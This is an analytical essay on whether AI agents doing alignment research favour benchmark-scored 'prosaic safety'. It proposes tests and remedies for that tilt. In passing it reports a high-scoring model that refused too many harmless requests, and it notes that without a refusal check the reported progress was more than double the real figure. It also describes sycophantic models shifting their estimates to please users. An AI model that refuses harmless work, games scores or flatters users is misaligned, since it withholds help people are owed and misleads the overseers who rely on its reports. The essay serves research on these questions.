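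A preference for prosaic safety could therefore come from the scoring, even if the training corpus were balanced. A company that rewards agents for raising benchmark scores will get more research that benchmarks can measure. If it then trains new agents on the most successful projects, they may learn to prefer that kind of research in general. Chen and colleagues recognise the related problem that their agents would have no score to improve when a failure is too new or rare to have a benchmark.

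The other schools vary in how much of their work a program can score. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish "crisp" tasks, where experts can agree whether an answer is correct, from "fuzzy" ones, where they may reasonably disagree. Proving a theorem is crisp, so AI agents could make rapid progress on some problems in agent foundations. Whether the theorem's idealised agent resembles a real AI system is a fuzzy question. Forum arguments about superintelligence and sceptics' predictions about adoption are even harder to score, because the relevant evidence doesn't exist yet.

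A benchmark score can leave out problems that matter to ethics researchers. The study's social bias benchmarks measure, among other things, differences in how a model describes men and women in reference letters. A method could remove those differences without giving a rejected job applicant any way to challenge the decision. An agent that defined "social bias" by the benchmark would treat the problem as largely solved, while many ethics researchers would say it had addressed only part of it.

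Even within prosaic safety, the choice of measure can determine what counts as progress. When Chen and colleagues scored one team on a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap. The same method closed 2.0% of the gap on a second prompt-injection benchmark and made the model worse by 11.9% on a third. In a separate run covering ten failures, the highest-scoring model reached 48.0 points but refused too many harmless requests. The best model that passed the check on refusals scored 21.6. Without that check, the agents would have reported more than twice as much progress.

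An experiment could help separate the effect of scoring from that of the corpus. Researchers could ask the same agent to choose among projects from all five schools, once with a leaderboard and once with only a written aim. If it favoured prosaic safety only with the leaderboard, scoring would be the likely cause. If it favoured prosaic safety both times, the cause could be the corpus, earlier training on scored tasks, or the merits of the projects.

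The question will matter more as models help to train their successors. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised the early version's alignment score to 65%, while the released version scored 72%. An agent in that role could pass on its own idea of which failures matter, unless people choose the targets, as they did in this study.

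### Echo or justified agreement

A model may favour a majority view because the evidence supports it, so it would be a mistake to call every such preference a bias. It would be equally mistaken to treat agreement between models as proof. A preference based on evidence should change when the evidence does, unlike one that only repeats what is common in the training data.

Agreement alone cannot distinguish the two. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one would expect. Suppose two models each answer 80% of the questions in a test correctly. If their successes were independent, both would be right on 64% of the questions and both wrong on 4%, so their results would match on 68%. But if 80% of the questions are easy and the rest very hard, both models might get exactly the same ones right, and their results would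 then match on every question without either having copied anything.

The citation study is ambiguous in the same way. Alemohammad and colleagues say the models might share preferences because they absorbed a consensus from training text, or because they judge similarly which papers are worth citing. The experts chose differently, which makes it less likely that every competent reader would agree with the models but doesn't prove that the models chose badly.

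### Four tests

A simple test would put the same question to a model in each school's terms. Researchers could describe one AI system, such as software that recommends whether to grant parole, and ask for its most serious risk and what research would address it. One version would use words such as "corrigible" and "misaligned", and another "accountability" and "recourse". If the recommended research changed, the wording would be affecting the agenda, but some changes would be appropriate because changing the terms can change the question. Whether the software accepts correction from its operators, for example, is a separate issue from whether a prisoner can appeal, so a good adviser should answer the two differently. People from several schools would first have to agree that the versions describe the same case. A stable answer wouldn't rule out a tilt, since it might come from a firm judgement,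 a strong tilt or a standard reply learned in post-training.

A variant would keep the text identical and change only its apparent source. *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (2026) does this for paper recommendations, swapping the details that signal high and low status and, in another condition, giving middling papers elite credentials. In a test on alignment research, the same proposal could appear once as a LessWrong post and once as a FAccT paper. A difference in scores would show that the source influenced the model, although some influence is reasonable if one venue checks what it publishes more carefully.

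Researchers could also test whether a model can state a school's case in a way that the school's members accept. Members would read the model's version alongside versions written by colleagues, without knowing which was which, and say which ones they would endorse. If few endorsed the model's version, the model may not understand the school, or may have learned a critic's caricature. If many did, that would show only that the model can explain the case when asked, and it might still ignore the case when choosing an experiment. The results would also depend on who took part, because members of the same school disagree. The judges should be people, since *LLM-REVal* found that model reviewers prefer papers written by models.

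The most direct way to test whether a model's view is an echo of its training data is to show the model new evidence against that view. Suppose a model gives 80% to the claim that current training methods will stop working on much more capable systems. Researchers then show it a result that would be four times as likely if the claim were false. By Bayes' rule, the odds should go from 4 to 1 to 1 to 1, so the model's estimate should fall to 50%. If it stayed near 80% after several such results, the view would look like an echo.

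That test can make a model seem more or less responsive to evidence than it is. A sycophantic model might lower its estimate because the user seems to want it to, so researchers should also test it with evidence for the view and, separately, with irrelevant text of the same length. A model that ignored invented results might be right to doubt them. Experts from different schools could also disagree about how strong a result is, and then there would be no single correct change to compare with the model's.

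Training models with one school's text removed or increased, as Tice and colleagues did with text about AI, would show whether that text causes the preference. If the preference disappeared when the text was removed, that would not prove the model had only been repeating what it read, because a person who had never read the arguments for a sound theory might not believe it either. If the preference remained, the model might have learned the same ideas from critics or journalists. Removing forum writing could also make a model worse at long arguments in general, so the comparison should include a model trained without an equal amount of similar text on another subject.

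These tests are best used together. If a model's preference depends on one school's text, changes with an author's affiliation and does not respond to contrary evidence, an echo explains it much better than justified agreement does.

### Possible remedies

Developers could fill gaps in the training data by licensing newspaper columns and books by sceptics, adding full ethics papers where they have only abstracts, and including transcripts of talks. No known experiment has tested whether this changes a model's views on alignment. The added text would at least give the model accurate versions of arguments it might otherwise learn from their opponents.

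Adding text in midtraining would be cheaper than rebuilding the whole corpus. In experiments by Tice and colleagues, adding text about well-behaved AI changed models' choices and lowered their scores on common tests of ability by no more than four percentage points. Nobody has tried adding writing from different alignment schools. The effect of a few thousand essays might also fade, as the effect of Brazilek and Tidmarsh's documents about animals did.

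Retrieval lets an agent read documents from every school while it works, so developers could correct an omission without retraining the model. But Alemohammad and colleagues gave models every paper equally often, and the models still cited a narrow selection. When the researchers removed the limit on citations, the models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers and no longer favoured some over others more than chance would predict. An agent might therefore need to discuss a minimum number of sources from each school, as well as have access to them. Each school would then get a mention, but the agent could still dismiss some in a sentence.

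Developers could also tell an agent to propose projects under several rival framings before choosing one. The closest evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, who ran extra searches in which agents could test only methods that a judging model rated as novel. The winning methods' novelty score rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. In the conversational tests, the novel method was much better than the usual one on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

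Another possible correction is to use a team of agents with different roles. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) describes VirSci, a system in which several agents discuss ideas. It scored 5.24 for novelty, compared with 4.94 for a single-agent system. The same survey warns that models' ideas tend to cluster however many agents take part. If one model played five agents, each from a different school, the discussion could still reflect only that model's idea of each school.

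Finally, developers could use post-training to reward fair descriptions and balanced advice. Bhatia and colleagues found that fine-tuning can quickly change a model's stances. It might not change the model's research decisions, though. *Justice in Judgment* found that model reviewers' final scores partly hid biases that appeared in their written reasoning and in the probabilities behind the scores. In a few cases, the models instead seemed to overcompensate and favoured lower-ranked institutions. An agent could likewise learn to describe five schools politely and still spend its whole budget on one, so developers would also need to check its research decisions.

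### What should balance mean?

Every remedy that changes the corpus needs a target. The invented shares below show how much the result depends on the principle.

| School | Equal shares | By number of researchers | By evidence, judged by an experimenter | By evidence, judged by a theorist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosaic safety | 20% | 40% | 45% | 20% |
| Agent foundations | 20% | 5% | 5% | 35% |
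| Rationalist forum writing | 20% | 10% | 10% | 25% |
| Academic AI ethics | 20% | 40% | 30% | 10% |
| Sceptical writing | 20% | 5% | 10% | 10% |

If a developer gave each school an equal share of the training text, the balance of views would depend on how the schools were defined. Dividing sceptics into those who think superintelligence impossible and those who think it a distraction, for example, would turn five schools into six and raise the sceptics' share from a fifth to a third. A small school might also have too little writing to fill its share, so the model would train on the same essays many times.

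Setting each school's share by its number of researchers would prevent a few prolific writers from dominating. However, headcounts partly reflect funding and fashion, and they don't measure how good a school's arguments are. Someone would also have to decide whether a regular forum commenter or a newspaper columnist counts as a researcher.

Setting each school's share by the strength of its evidence seems to suit research best. But the schools accept different kinds of evidence, which is why the last two columns of the table differ so much. Whoever sets the weights would have to settle part of the dispute that the model is supposed to help investigate. The right weights also depend on the question. An interview study may be excellent evidence about how people experience an automated decision but irrelevant to whether a model hides its goals.

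The main objection to equal shares is that they can make weak views look strong. If 95 careful studies support one conclusion and 5 poor ones support another, a corpus with equal amounts of text for each would mislead a model about the evidence. An agent trained on it might waste money on bad ideas or treat a settled question as open.

A model can learn the case for every view well without treating all the views as equally likely to be true. A historian of physics can explain why nineteenth-century physicists believed in the luminiferous aether, a substance that supposedly carried light, without believing in it. The example also shows why minority views deserve space in a corpus. Bowkis and colleagues point out that physicists widely accepted the aether despite a lack of supporting evidence, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 forced them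 to abandon it. A corpus that weighted views by how many physicists held them in 1880 would have given most of its space to this mistaken one.

The reply may be harder to apply to a language model than to a historian, because a model learns a view's content and how plausible it is from the same text. Developers could try to separate the two by including each school's best case in the training data, along with its critics' replies and clear descriptions of the evidence. The restatement and new-evidence tests could then check whether a model keeps its knowledge of a view separate from its confidence in it.

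For an AI that does alignment research, a minimum level of understanding of each school is probably a better target than fixed shares of the training data. Developers could add text from a school until its members accept the model's account of their case. Small schools with distinctive ideas might need extra weight, while large ones might already have more than enough text. The model's confidence in each view should then depend on the evidence for each question.

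How to divide research effort is a separate decision. A laboratory that gives an approach only a 10% chance of being right might still assign some agents to it, especially if hundreds already work on its preferred approach and one more would add little. Bowkis and colleagues count such decisions, including whether a body of research is broad enough, among the tasks that people find hardest to supervise.
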